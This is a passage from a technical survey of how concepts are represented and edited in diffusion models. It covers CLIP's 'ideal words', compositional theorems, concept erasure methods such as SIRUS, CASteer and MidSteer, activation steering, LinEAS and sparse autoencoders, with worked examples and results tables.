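where u₀ is the average of all the embeddings, the colour vectors sum to zero and so do the object vectors. The vector for green now describes how green captions differ from the average caption in the set, so it depends on which other colours are there.

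Real embeddings are rarely decomposable exactly, but averaging gives the closest decomposable set, as measured by squared error. Suppose an encoder gives these embeddings, whose three entries stand for green colour, being a house and being made of glass:

| | Bike | House |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 0) |
| Green | (4, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 4) |

The encoder has taken "green house" to mean a greenhouse. The shift from red to green is (4, 0, 0) for bikes and (0, 0, 4) for houses, so the set fails the test. The average of all four vectors is u₀ = (1, 2, 1). The two green captions average (2, 2, 2), which makes the vector for green (1, 0, 1), and the two house captions average (0, 4, 2), which makes the vector for house (−1, 2, 1). The approximation for "green house" is then

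(1, 2, 1) + (1, 0, 1) + (−1, 2, 1) = (1, 4, 3).

It is slightly greener and less glassy than the original. Trager and colleagues call the centred vectors "ideal words" because they function like words but are not the embeddings of actual words.

A larger table weakens the odd meaning further. If "green house" is the only caption that departs from additivity in a table of m colours and n objects, the approximation keeps a fraction 1/m + 1/n − 1/(mn) of the departure. That is 75% with two colours and two objects, and 40% with five colours and four objects, where the approximation of "green house" would be (2.4, 4, 1.6).

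Trager and colleagues used a table of that larger size to make pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1. In the prompt "a photo of a green house", the word "house" altered the meaning of "green". When they replaced the prompt's embedding with the sum of u₀ and the ideal words for green and house, "green" referred to the colour. They could also bring back the greenhouse meaning by computing the ideal word for green from houses alone. In the example above, this gives (0, 4, 4) − (0, 4, 2) = (0, 0, 2), which has only a glass component. In the real model, strengthening the corresponding vector made the pictures look more like greenhouses.

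Ideal words for colours from one table also worked with objects from another, although Trager and colleagues doubled the object vectors to keep the objects central in the picture. Adding a third concept, the setting, worked for "on the beach" and "on a street" but not for "underwater" or "in a volcano". The researchers presented these pictures as illustrations and did not count how often the method succeeded.

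### When CLIP's embeddings decompose

For CLIP's single vectors, additivity has an exact meaning in terms of probability. CLIP gives a caption x the vector uₓ and a picture y the vector v_y, and it scores their match by the dot product of the two. Trager and colleagues treat these scores as a joint probability distribution over captions and pictures:

log p(x, y) = uₓ·v_y + constant.

They then prove that the embeddings of a table of captions are decomposable exactly when the concepts are independent given any picture. The probabilities are defined only over the captions in the table, and the proof assumes that the picture vectors span the whole space.

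One direction is short. If the embeddings decompose, the probability of a colour and an object given the picture y is proportional to

exp(u_colour·v_y) · exp(u_object·v_y).

This is a function of the colour times a function of the object, so the two are independent.

For the other direction, suppose that colour and object are independent given every picture. The odds of green against red must then be the same for bikes as for houses:

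p(green, bike | y) / p(red, bike | y) = p(green, house | y) / p(red, house | y).

Taking logarithms and inserting the formula for log p(x, y) gives

[u(green, bike) − u(red, bike) − u(green, house) + u(red, house)]·v_y = 0.

The vector in brackets is, up to sign, the interaction between colour and object. Its dot product with every picture vector is zero, and the picture vectors span the space, so the vector in brackets is zero. The same holds for any two colours and any two objects, so the embeddings pass the test of differences.

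In the greenhouse example, suppose a picture of a glass house has the vector (0, 0.5, 0.5). Its four scores are 0 for both bikes, 2 for the red house and 4 for the green house. If the object is a house, green is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as red, but if it is a bike, the two colours are equally likely. The odds of the colour therefore depend on the object.

A clear picture can violate the condition even if it leaves hardly any doubt about either concept, because the equation also constrains the odds between captions that are both very unlikely. A weaker condition is enough for classification. Classifying with ideal words gives the same caption as classifying with the original embeddings if the most likely colour is the same for every object and the most likely object is the same for every colour.

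Trager and colleagues also show that the embeddings must decompose exactly if, for image vectors in every direction, the full ranking of each concept's values does not depend on the other concepts. The vectors of real images do not point in every direction. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) recounts earlier findings that CLIP's text and image vectors occupy separate regions and that even vectors of the same kind are spread very unevenly.

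CLIP scales its embeddings to length 1, so they lie on a sphere. The four corners of a parallelogram can all lie on a sphere only if it is a rectangle, so if the embeddings decompose exactly, the shifts for different concepts must be orthogonal. When they decompose only approximately, the sum of ideal words usually does not have length 1. Trager and colleagues do not rescale it, because length has no meaning of its own in the probability model.

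### How this differs from causal separability

Causal separability, the condition that makes scores additive, describes how concepts produce a picture. Whether the concepts are independent given the picture also depends on how often they occur together, because it concerns inferring the concepts from the picture.

Suppose that sex and profession affect separate parts of a picture, but 90% of nurses are women and 90% of mathematicians are men. If a picture is too blurred to show either, learning that the person is a nurse makes it much more likely that the person is a woman. Sex and profession are therefore not independent given that picture, even though causal separability holds.

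The effect on the embeddings is easy to calculate. Let I be the interaction vector, u(woman, nurse) − u(man, nurse) − u(woman, mathematician) + u(man, mathematician). Under causal separability, everything that depends on the picture cancels, which leaves

I·v_y = log[(0.9/0.1) / (0.1/0.9)] = log 81 ≈ 4.4

for every picture y, if the two professions are described by these percentages in the model's distribution. The interaction is not zero, so the embeddings do not decompose. But it has the same dot product with every picture vector, so it does not help to tell one picture from another. The true score has no such interaction, because the gradient with respect to the picture removes any term that is the same for all pictures.

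In another respect, independence given the picture is a weaker condition, because the picture need not be divisible into parts that can be reassembled. Trager and colleagues describe decomposability as a relaxed version of the causal condition. The formulas for the two conditions coincide when the concepts are independent overall.

### How well ideal words work in CLIP

Some additivity comes from captions that share words, as "a red car" and "a red house" do. Trager and colleagues measured the average squared distance from CLIP's embeddings to their best decomposable approximation. For captions built from adjectives and objects in MIT-States, a dataset of labelled photos, it was 0.23, compared with 0.78 between pairs of embeddings. In an encoder with random weights, the figures were 0.04 and 0.10, so even an untrained encoder can look partly additive.

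The words "king", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" make a better test because they share no such text. Their embeddings formed a roughly additive pattern in the trained encoder but not in the random one. Idioms such as "cold shoulder" and "big apple" weakened additivity, as expected when a phrase means something other than its parts.

Ideal words also keep much of the information that CLIP uses to classify pictures. MIT-States has 115 adjectives and 245 objects, so the usual method compares each picture with 28,175 captions. Ideal words reduce these to 360 vectors, and the share of pictures for which CLIP got both labels right rose from 7.7% to 11.5%. On a dataset of shoes, it fell from 12.4% to 10.8%. These results show that the approximation does little harm, although CLIP's accuracy on such pairs is low with either method.

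Averaging can also remove an unwanted concept from a classifier. CLIP's accuracy at telling blond from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, differed between men and women, presumably because the hair captions also carried information about sex. Trager and colleagues added phrases such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female" to both captions and averaged the embeddings for each hair colour. If the embeddings are additive, the part for sex is the same in both averages and cancels when the classifier compares them.

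They compared this with a method by Chuang and co-authors that projects out the unwanted concept and then calibrates the projection. Waterbirds, the other dataset, asks for the type of bird and has the background as the unwanted concept. The gap is the average accuracy minus the accuracy for the worst group:

| Method | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, gap | Waterbirds, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
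| Original captions | 72.8% | 87.6% | 14.9 points | 39.1 points |
| Calibrated projection | 76.1% | 86.2% | 10.1 points | 15.7 points |
| Ideal words | 83.9% | 85.5% | 1.6 points | 23.3 points |

The 2023 result on CelebA is striking for such a simple method, but the calibrated projection did better on Waterbirds. Neither test involves generating images. For classification, it is enough that the component for sex cancels, but an image model has to generate a particular person, and the theory does not establish whether an averaged embedding would lead it to generate men and women in equal numbers.

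The approach can also combine text with pictures. To search for photos of a particular shirt, Trager and colleagues took the average embedding of five photos of it, subtracted the average for shirts in general, and added the difference to the embedding of a text query. This scored 37.0 on a retrieval measure where 100 means that the right photo always comes first, compared with 28.4 for a method that trains a new word for each item. Without the subtraction, it scored 22.1. The subtraction presumably helps because it cancels whatever separates CLIP's picture vectors from its text vectors, so only the differences need to match.

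### Which attribute belongs to which object

A sum of word vectors cannot show which attribute belongs to which object. "A red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" contain the same words, so their sums are identical. Kang and colleagues argue that this problem is built into CLIP. According to their main theorem, no space of unit vectors compared by cosine can represent both the basic content of pictures and the pairing of attributes with objects.

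Their argument begins with a lemma that the embedding of a picture with two objects must be a combination of the embeddings of the single objects. They prove it by looking for the vector that maximizes total similarity to the two objects minus total similarity to all others. This requirement is stronger than their stated condition, which only requires each object in the picture to match better than any absent one. Many vectors could satisfy that condition without being such a combination, so the lemma depends on what they choose to maximize.

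Decomposability does not rule out such pairings either. If the colour of the cube and the colour of the sphere are two separate concepts, with different vectors for "red cube" and "red sphere", the embeddings of the two captions can be additive and still differ. But then the same vector for red can't be reused across objects, and that reuse was a large part of the appeal of ideal words. The theorem also does not apply directly to Stable Diffusion, which receives a whole sequence of token vectors.

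### Why recognizing new combinations can require additivity

The theorem by Uselis and colleagues mentioned earlier derives additive vectors and orthogonal shifts in an image encoder from three requirements on linear classifiers that see only some combinations of concepts in training:

- **Divisibility:** for every combination of values, the classifiers assign that combination to some region of the space.
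- **Transferability:** after training on any permitted set of combinations, the classifiers label every combination correctly.
- **Stability:** the classifiers give the same probabilities whichever permitted set the training used.

The theorem covers k concepts with two values each. A permitted set can be any 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, which is one more than half of them, or one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single concept. With ten concepts, the first kind of set contains 513 of the 1,024 combinations and the second contains 11. With two concepts, any three of the four combinations form a permitted set of both kinds.

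The proof is easiest to follow with two colours and two objects. When gradient descent trains a linear classifier on examples that a line or plane can separate, the classifier's direction approaches that of the maximum-margin separator, which leaves the widest gap between the classes. The separator's weight vector w is parallel to the shortest line between the classes. With w scaled suitably, examples at the edges of the gap score +1 or −1, and all others score further from zero.

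If the colour classifier is trained on a red bike, a green bike and a red house, the green bike is the only green example, so it lies at the edge of the gap and scores +1. Each of the four combinations is the only example of its colour in some permitted set, and stability means that every permitted set gives the same classifier. Both green combinations must therefore score exactly +1 and both red ones exactly −1. In the same way, the object classifier gives both bikes −1 and both houses +1.

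In the training set above, the shortest line from the green bike to the red examples ends at a point P somewhere between the red bike and the red house. If the training set is instead the red bike, the green bike and the green house, the shortest line from the red bike ends at a point Q between the green bike and the green house. Both lines must fit the same w, so

green bike − P = Q − red bike,

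and therefore P + Q = red bike + green bike. The object classifier gives each bike −1. If P or Q lay any distance towards a house, its score would be higher than −1 and the two sides could not be equal. So P is the red bike itself, Q is the green bike, and the shift from the red bike to the green bike is 2w/|w|².

The same argument gives the same shift for houses, which proves additivity. Changing a bike into a house leaves the colour score unchanged, so that change must be at right angles to w. Since w is parallel to the shift in colour, the two shifts are orthogonal. Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse for two-valued concepts, that classifiers can meet the requirements if the vectors are additive and the shifts are orthogonal.

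This proof relies mainly on stability. Without it, Uselis and colleagues can construct sets of vectors that linear classifiers label perfectly, but for which an additive fit explains as little as 32% of the variance. Real classifiers trained on different pictures never give exactly the same probabilities, and the theorem does not bound how far from additive the vectors can be when the probabilities agree only roughly. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealization and leave approximate versions to future work. They also keep the encoder fixed while they retrain the classifiers, whereas in practice a company trains the encoder once, on one collection of data.

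### How many dimensions recognition needs

A separate result is that the number of dimensions, d, must be at least k if linear classifiers label every combination of k concepts correctly. This bound does not require stability and holds for any number of values per concept.

To see why, we can take two values of each concept. The boundary between them is a flat surface, and the k surfaces must divide the space into at least 2^k regions, one for each combination. This is impossible in fewer than k dimensions. For example, three lines in a plane create at most seven regions, but three concepts with two values each have eight combinations. k dimensions are always enough, since each concept can have its own axis.

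The lower bound of 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions for k concepts with n values each requires a stronger assumption, that each classifier gives one fixed score whenever its value is present and another whenever it is absent. For three concepts with ten values each, this assumption raises the minimum from three dimensions to 28.

### What the image encoders show

Uselis and colleagues found that an additive fit explained 40 to 60% of the variance (R²) in vectors from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO encoders. They used three sets of pictures, of simple shapes, objects on a robotic platform and computer-generated animals. Before measuring R², they discarded the parts of the vectors that the classifiers did not use, so irrelevant information cannot account for the unexplained variance.

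They also compared the directions in which different values depart from the average. The average absolute cosine was 0.53 to 0.55 between values of the same concept and about 0.1 between values of different concepts. An encoder with random weights had an average of 0.32 between concepts, so training brings the directions of different concepts closer to right angles. They are still further from right angles than random directions, which have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03 in 768 dimensions, a common size for these encoders.

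Encoders with a higher R² were also better at recognizing unfamiliar combinations. Uselis and colleagues trained classifiers on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others, and they found this correlation in all three sets of pictures. The correlation fits the theory, although a better encoder might score higher on both measures without one causing the other.

All of these are image encoders, not image generators. The theorem derives additivity from what linear classifiers require, but a generator's prompt embedding doesn't have to be readable by a linear classifier. The generator passes the embedding through many nonlinear layers, which could in principle extract the same concepts from vectors that are far from additive.

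### Finding directions with gradients

One can instead look for the directions in the embedding that matter to a particular generator. Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, do this without naming any attributes in advance. For a prompt such as "A picture of a cat", their program does the following:

1. It generates many pictures from the prompt and picks two of them.
2. It adds noise to one and uses the network to estimate the clean picture, given the same prompt.
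3. It computes the squared difference between this estimate and the other picture.
4. It calculates the gradient of that difference with respect to the embedding of the word "cat".

Moving the embedding against the gradient brings the estimate closer to the other picture. If the two pictures show cats of different breeds, the gradient may point along a direction for breed. The program collects 10,000 gradients and finds their main directions using principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each gradient from a few entries in a learned list of directions.

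The formula for the gradient shows why this works. If ŷ is the estimate, y₂ the other picture and J the matrix of rates at which ŷ changes with the embedding, the gradient is

g = 2·Jᵀ(ŷ − y₂).

Suppose the embedding has three entries, the picture has two, and J has the rows (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). If ŷ − y₂ = (1, 3), then g = 2·(2, 3, 0) = (4, 6, 0). The third entry of the embedding does not affect the picture, so the third entry of every gradient is zero, and the gradients span only directions that change the picture.

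However, J depends on the prompt. Skierś and colleagues recover the directions that matter near one embedding (a tangent space), and these may differ between "cat" and "dog". This is a much weaker claim than composability, which requires one subspace to work at every embedding.

To check the method against a known answer, they trained a small diffusion model on pictures of a single shape. Squares varied only in colour, triangles also in size, and circles also in position. The model received these attributes through a 64-dimensional embedding, so the true subspace was known. Recall is the share of the true subspace that the recovered one covers, and precision is the share of the recovered subspace that lies within the true one:

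| Shape | True dimension | Estimated dimension | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 3 | 3 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| Triangle | 4 | 4 | 0.939 | 0.939 |
| Circle | 6 | 8 | 0.968 | 0.726 |

A random three-dimensional subspace would have a recall of about 3/64, or 0.05, for the square. For the circle, Skierś and colleagues moved the embedding along the two surplus directions, and the picture changed six to nine times as much as it did along random directions. The model evidently became sensitive to directions that never varied in training, so the subspace describes the network as well as the data. But they had built the embedding by mapping the attributes into it linearly, so the experiment shows that the method can find a linear subspace where one exists, not that text embeddings contain one.

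The correct directions for a large model are unknown, so Skierś and colleagues compared the directions they found in a fast version of SDXL with random directions of the same length. The found directions changed pictures of cats by 0.230 on a measure of visible difference, compared with 0.068 for random ones, and the ratio was about three to one for all five subjects. This confirms that the model is far more sensitive to some directions than to others, but it does not show that each direction stands for a single concept. They report that some directions have no clear meaning and that a strong change to one word can alter other subjects in the picture.

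Fast models tend to produce similar pictures, and random combinations of three of the directions made the pictures more varied. A vision-language model judged that the intended subject, rather than the background or style, was the main difference in about 97% of the pairs it compared.

Skierś and colleagues also argue that a straight line in the prompt embedding becomes strongly curved in CLIP's picture embedding. They moved in equal steps between prompts such as "Person" and "Old person", and the average cosine between successive steps in CLIP's space was −0.47. A straight path would give 1, and a smooth curve would also give a positive value. Successive differences between independent random points have a correlation of −0.5, so the figure suggests that small, irregular changes in the pictures obscured any steady movement. The result is a reason to be careful when measuring one model's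 directions with another model, but it is weak evidence about the shape of the path.

### Removing a concept with its aliases

Another way to build a concept's subspace is from different names, or aliases, for the concept. *Inference-Time Concept Suppression and Video-Centric Evaluation for Text-to-Video Models* (Chen and Feng, 2026) uses this approach in SIRUS, a method that keeps unwanted concepts out of generated videos. SIRUS inserts each alias into phrases such as "a video of [alias] in a scene", collects the embeddings of the alias's tokens, subtracts their average and computes the leading singular vectors. These vectors define a projection P onto the concept's subspace.

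When a user's prompt contains an alias, or a token whose embedding is similar to the subspace, the program changes that token's embedding e to

e − α·P·e,

where α sets the strength. With α = 1 it removes the whole component. The other tokens stay as they are, which protects the rest of the prompt.

These aliases keep the concept fixed and vary the wording, which is almost the opposite of what the spanning prompts in concept algebra do. Subtracting their average can therefore remove the part they share. Suppose two aliases have the embeddings (5, 1) and (5, −1), where the first entry is the concept. Their differences from the average are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the leading singular vector has no component along the concept. SIRUS can add the average to the subspace, which would fix this example, but the average may also contain whatever is common to all nouns in such phrases.

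SIRUS also intervenes during sampling. At each step, it makes an extra prediction from prompts that contain the concept, subtracts the prediction for the edited prompt, and steers sampling away from the difference. The extra predictions require more computation, so SIRUS loses some of the efficiency that makes embedding edits attractive.

Chen and Feng tested SIRUS on the video model CogVideoX with five concepts. They counted a video as a success if a classifier detected the concept in fewer than four of 16 frames:

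| Concept | SIRUS | VideoEraser, an earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 80% | 52% |
| Church | 48% | 34% |
| Garbage truck | 80% | 30% |
| Parachute | 50% | 28% |
| Van Gogh style | 94% | 78% |
| Average | 70.4% | 44.4% |

The average quality score fell only from 0.834 to 0.818. On a second video model, Wan2.2, the average success rate was 73.6%, and churches and parachutes were again the hardest to remove.

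Chen and Feng tested what each part contributes by switching parts off in the nudity test. Without the projection, success fell from 80% to 62%, so the subspace helps. Without the intervention during sampling, it fell to 42%, even though the program still edited the embedding. One likely reason is that a text encoder mixes information between tokens, so the rest of the prompt can still carry the concept after the program edits the tokens that name it. Chen and Feng also suggest that the video network can restore the concept from what it learned in training, which no change to the prompt's embedding would prevent.

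## Directions inside the image network

The image network can still restore a concept that was removed from the prompt's embedding. Another method, called steering, edits the network's activations, which are the vectors it computes while removing noise. Once researchers have a vector for the concept, steering usually adds little computation, because sampling computes the activations anyway.

### The bottleneck of the U-Net

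A U-Net shrinks the noisy picture in stages to a small grid, called the bottleneck, with a long vector at each position. It then expands this grid into a full-size noise prediction. *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2022) names the space of bottleneck activations "h-space" and proposes editing the meaning of a picture there.

Kwon and colleagues used models that took no text and each generated a single kind of picture, such as faces, dogs, churches or bedrooms. They used text only to find a direction, by describing the desired change in words and using CLIP to optimize an offset to the activations (as described by Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023, in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*). Haas and colleagues list three properties of these offsets: the same offset has the same effect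 on different pictures, a longer offset has a stronger effect, and the sum of offsets for several attributes changes all of them. These properties describe what happens when the activations are changed, so they do not require the activations themselves to be additive.

Kwon and colleagues also changed the sampler. At each step, a sampler that adds no fresh noise uses the predicted noise e twice, first to estimate the clean picture and then to put some noise back:

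y_next = a_next·(y − σ·e)/a + σ_next·e.

Suppose an edit changes e by δ, and a rises from 0.6 to 0.62 in this step. The first term changes by −0.827δ and the second by 0.785δ, so the net change is only −0.042δ, about a twentieth of the first term's change. Kwon and colleagues therefore use the edited activations only in the first term, which requires a second run of the network at each edited step. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) describes the full schedule, in which the program edits during the early steps, then samples normally, and adds fresh noise in the last steps. Haas and colleagues found that using the edit in only one term amplifies it but is not essential. They used the edit in both terms and avoided the second run.

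h-space is not a complete representation of the picture. Connections that skip the bottleneck carry information directly from the shrinking half of the U-Net to the expanding half. When Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck activations of two faces and left the starting noise alone, the sex of the people changed places but the backgrounds did not. Their face model has 512 numbers at each of 8 × 8 positions, or 32,768 in all, compared with 196,608 in the picture.

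### Principal components and labelled examples

Haas and colleagues looked for directions without using text. In one method, they generated many faces, saved the bottleneck activations and computed the principal components separately for each step. The leading components changed pose, sex, age and smile. Random vectors of the same length made only minor changes, and longer ones quickly ruined the picture. But principal components only maximize variance, so each one may not match a single concept. They were harder to interpret in models trained on churches and bedrooms, where the pictures vary more than aligned faces do.

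A second method searches for the vectors that most change the predicted noise for a single face. These vectors produced local changes, such as opening the mouth or closing the eyes, and had similar effects when Haas and colleagues applied them to other faces.

The third method uses labels. A classifier scores the generated faces for an attribute such as glasses, and the program subtracts the average activations of the lowest-scoring faces from those of the highest-scoring ones. The problem is that people with glasses may also be older, so the difference may include age. To correct for this, Haas and colleagues removed from each direction its projection onto the span of the others. They then edited 100 random faces along each direction, repeated this ten times, and measured the effects with CLIP:

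| Direction | Intended effect, before | Largest other effect, before | Intended effect, after | Largest other effect, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | 0.31 (sex) | 0.24 | 0.20 (glasses) |
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.68 (age) | 0.38 | 0.36 (hat) |
| Age | 0.74 | 0.66 (sex) | 0.59 | 0.38 (glasses) |
| Sex | 0.66 | 0.58 (age) | 0.39 | 0.20 (smile) |
| Hat | 0.41 | 0.66 (sex) | 0.44 | 0.13 (smile) |

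Before the correction, three of the five directions each changed another attribute more than the one it was meant to change. After the correction, none did, although the glasses direction still affected hats almost as much as glasses.

The correction is imperfect because the directions it removes are mixtures too. Suppose the true shifts for glasses and age are (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the measured directions are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) because older people in the samples wear glasses more often. Removing from the glasses direction its projection onto the age direction leaves (0.6, −0.3), which adds glasses but also makes the person younger. Removing the projection onto the true age shift would leave only glasses, but that shift is unknown.

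### Steering with a difference of means

*Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) also uses the bottleneck, in a text-to-image latent diffusion model, to transfer an artist's style. It reports that the activations for different artists form separate clusters at every step. Separate clusters do not show that one fixed vector changes the style of every subject.

Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, chose the cross-attention layers instead, because these are where information from the prompt enters the image network. A cross-attention layer produces one vector for each patch of the picture, which tells that patch what to take from the text. To find the vector for a concept such as the baroque style, their program does the following:

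1. It generates pictures from pairs of prompts such as "A picture of a man, baroque style" and "A picture of a man".
2. It records the output of every cross-attention layer at every step and averages it over all patches and all prompts of each kind.
3. It subtracts the average without the concept from the average with it and scales the result to length 1.

This gives one vector s for each layer and step. Gaintseva and colleagues used 50 pairs of prompts for concrete concepts such as Snoopy and 210 for abstract ones such as nudity. During generation, the program changes each patch's output c to

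c − β·(c·s)·s.

With β = 1, this removes the projection onto s. With β = 2, the paper's usual setting, it reverses the component along s and keeps the vector's length the same. For s = (1, 0), the output (3, 4) becomes (0, 4) in the first case and (−3, 4) in the second. With "clipping", the program changes only patches with a positive component along s. In pictures of Snoopy, the patches that formed the dog had large components along the Snoopy vector, so the edit mainly affects those patches. In pictures of Pikachu or an ordinary dog, all patches had small components.

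The main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4. On prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, a detector found 646 exposed body parts without steering, 12 with steering and 7 with clipping. It found 182 with UCE, the weight-editing method from the test on professions. After Gaintseva and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o recognized it in 25% of the pictures, down from 95%, while its accuracy for other artists fell from 95% to 86%. With the nudity vector applied to ordinary captions, the average score for how well pictures matched their captions fell only from 31.34 to 31.09, so the vector does not work simply by damaging every picture.

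*EquiSteer* (2026) extends the method from removing concepts to reducing bias. Adding a multiple of the vector strengthens the concept and subtracting one weakens it, so the same operation could in principle make a generated mathematician more or less likely to be a woman.

Like a direction from spanning prompts, a difference of means includes whatever else differs between the two sets. Using 50 pairs averages out the quirks of individual prompts, but not what all the pictures of Snoopy have in common, such as white fur and a cartoon outline. The vector also depends on the prompts without the concept. "A picture of a man" probably yields a photo, so the vector for "baroque style" may include the whole difference between photos and paintings.

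### When removing the projection is optimal

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) shows when this kind of erasure is optimal. It builds on LEACE, an earlier method that looks for the smallest change to a set of vectors that removes all their covariance with a concept's label. Without that covariance, no linear predictor trained on squared error can do better than a constant guess. *MidSteer* allows only affine changes, which multiply a vector by a matrix and add a constant vector. Its theorem states that removing the projection onto the difference of means is optimal if the activations have uncorrelated coordinates with mean zero and variance 1.

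One half of the result does not need the standardization. If a fraction p of the activations have the concept, the covariance between an activation h and the label C is

Cov(h, C) = p·(1 − p)·(mean with the concept − mean without it).

This is a multiple of s, so removing the projection onto s always removes the covariance. Standardization helps keep the change small. Suppose the component along s averages 11 in pictures with Snoopy and 9 in an equal number without him, and is uncorrelated with the rest of the activation. Removing the projection sets the component to 0 in every picture, far from any normal value. LEACE sets it to the overall average, 10, which hides Snoopy equally well from a linear predictor and disturbs the network much less. With either method, later nonlinear layers may still detect him.

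MidSteer is designed to replace one concept with another. With β = 2, ordinary steering is a reflection, so a vector that turns horses into motorcycles also turns motorcycles into horses. MidSteer instead uses the smallest affine change that gives the activations the same covariance with the label "horse" as they originally had with "motorcycle". In SDXL, all the methods turned horses into motorcycles about equally well. But when the prompt was already for a motorcycle, the CLIP score for "motorcycle" fell from 70.7 to 52.9 with ordinary steering and stayed at 70.7 with MidSteer. MidSteer also changed pictures of cows less. On FID, which measures the difference between sets of pictures, the change was 23.9, compared with 42.7 for ordinary steering. MidSteer requires more data, since Gaintseva and colleagues estimated the overall covariance from a sample of 50,000.

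### Learned maps

A single vector shifts activations without changing their spread. LinEAS, introduced by Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, learns a scale and a shift for each entry of an activation:

T(z) = ω·z + b.

The program needs a set of prompts without the desired style and a set with it, but the prompts don't have to be paired. Rodríguez and colleagues used 32 prompts of each kind. For every entry, the program sorts the edited values from the first set and the original values from the second, then computes the squared differences between values of the same rank. Training adjusts ω and b to reduce these differences. For example, if an entry takes the values 1, 2 and 3 without the style and 7, 3 and 5 with it, the map 2z + 1 gives 3, 5 and 7, which match exactly. The best shift without scaling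 adds 3 to each value and gives 4, 5 and 6.

An edit in one layer changes the input to all later layers. LinEAS accounts for these effects by training all the maps together, whereas earlier methods fitted each layer separately. LinEAS also penalizes unnecessary changes, so many entries can stay as they are.

Rodríguez and colleagues applied LinEAS to the normalization layers of DMD2, an image model they ran with a single denoising step. They compared it with two earlier steering methods on 20 prompts and five styles: anime, art nouveau, cyberpunk, sketch and watercolour. Ten people chose the picture that best combined prompt and style while staying faithful to the unedited picture. They preferred LinEAS in 63.3% of 1,000 judgments, and the other two methods in 24.4% and 12.4%. On CLIP's measure of style, LinEAS scored only slightly higher than the stronger of the other two methods, 0.30 to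 0.29. The study is good evidence that LinEAS makes better pictures than these two methods, but it did not include the simplest alternative, naming the style in the prompt.

When ω is not 1, the shift T(z) − z depends on z, so LinEAS does not assume a fixed direction. It instead assumes that a program can treat each entry separately. Suppose two entries are each 1 or −1 equally often, and they always have the same sign in pictures with the style and opposite signs in pictures without it. Each entry then has the same distribution in both sets, so the training measure shows no difference to correct at that layer. Rotating the activations would also change which edits the method can make, although it would change only the coordinates of each subspace.

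### Sparse autoencoders

All these methods on text-conditioned models start from a concept that the user names. Sparse autoencoders, which Skierś and colleagues used on gradients, can instead learn their list of directions, called features, from activations without labels. They approximate each activation h as

h ≈ s₁·f₁ + s₂·f₂ + … + s_n·f_n,

up to a constant vector, where most of the coefficients are zero. The list can contain more directions than the space has dimensions. For example, with the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the vector (1.2, 1.6) is 1.2 times the first plus 1.6 times the second, but also simply twice the third. A sparse autoencoder favours the second description because it uses fewer features.

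In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that needs only one to four steps. They chose four of the 11 blocks that take in text, and recorded what each block added to the activations at 16 × 16 positions. 1.5 million prompts gave 384 million vectors per block. Their best autoencoders had 5,120 features, four times the number of dimensions in each vector, and used 160 features at a time.

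To edit a picture, the program adds a multiple of one feature's vector to the block's output at chosen positions. Guidance combines predictions from two runs of the network, one with the prompt and one without. If a feature changes both predictions by δ, most of the effect cancels and the guided prediction also changes by only δ. Surkov and colleagues therefore add the feature in the run with the prompt and subtract it in the run without one. At a guidance scale of 7.5, equal and opposite effects change the guided prediction by 7.5δ + 6.5δ = 14δ.

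Surkov and colleagues tested the features on 296 pairs of prompts, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with "bunny" instead of "pig". A program generated both pictures from the same noise, located the animals, identified the features that differed most between the two runs, and transferred them from one run to the other. For the same amount of visible change, features brought the picture closer to the other prompt than individual neurons or plain steering did, in every type of edit except deleting objects. Plain steering transferred the block's entire output within the selected regions. The researchers call this baseline highly effective, and the results for features approached it as they transferred more features. The autoencoder's main advantage is thus that it can transfer only part of the difference.

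The blocks also had different roles. One of the later blocks mattered most for colour, material, background and style, and another for changing objects and details. The block in the bottleneck contributed little to the edits. This is surprising after the work on h-space but compatible with it, because the models in that work took no text, and Surkov and colleagues studied only what one block adds, not the whole bottleneck activation.

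*SAeUron* (2025), by Cywiński and Deja, removes concepts by suppressing the autoencoder features associated with them. It trains the autoencoders on activations taken after cross-attention at several denoising steps. It reports the best results on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for removing styles and objects. In the CASteer paper's nudity test, SAeUron left 18 exposed body parts, compared with 7 for CASteer. SAeUron also slows generation by about 10% and is less accurate on content that was not in the autoencoders' training data.

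A feature may not match a human concept. *SAEmnesia* (2025) points out that SAeUron's training can spread one concept over several features, and uses labelled concepts to counter this. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) also adds a training signal based on concept identity. Both methods lose part of the original appeal, which was finding the directions without labels.

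Unlike concept subspaces, sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that only a few features are active at once. With 5,120 features in 1,280 dimensions, the features cannot all be orthogonal, so changing one also changes the projection onto others. These overlaps do little harm when few features are active. If a concept needs a plane, as the circle of months does in language models, it has to be split across several features, and no single feature represents the whole concept.

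### Fixed vectors and recomputed subspaces

Concept algebra computes a new subspace for every noisy picture, whereas most steering methods prepare their vectors in advance:

| Method | Same direction for all pictures? | Same direction for all steps? | What sets the size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept algebra | No | No | Another prompt |
| Labelled directions in h-space | Yes | No | The user |
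| CASteer on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Yes | No | The component in each patch |
| CASteer on SDXL | Yes | Yes | The component in each patch |
| LinEAS | Not if it rescales entries | Tested with one step only | The learned map |
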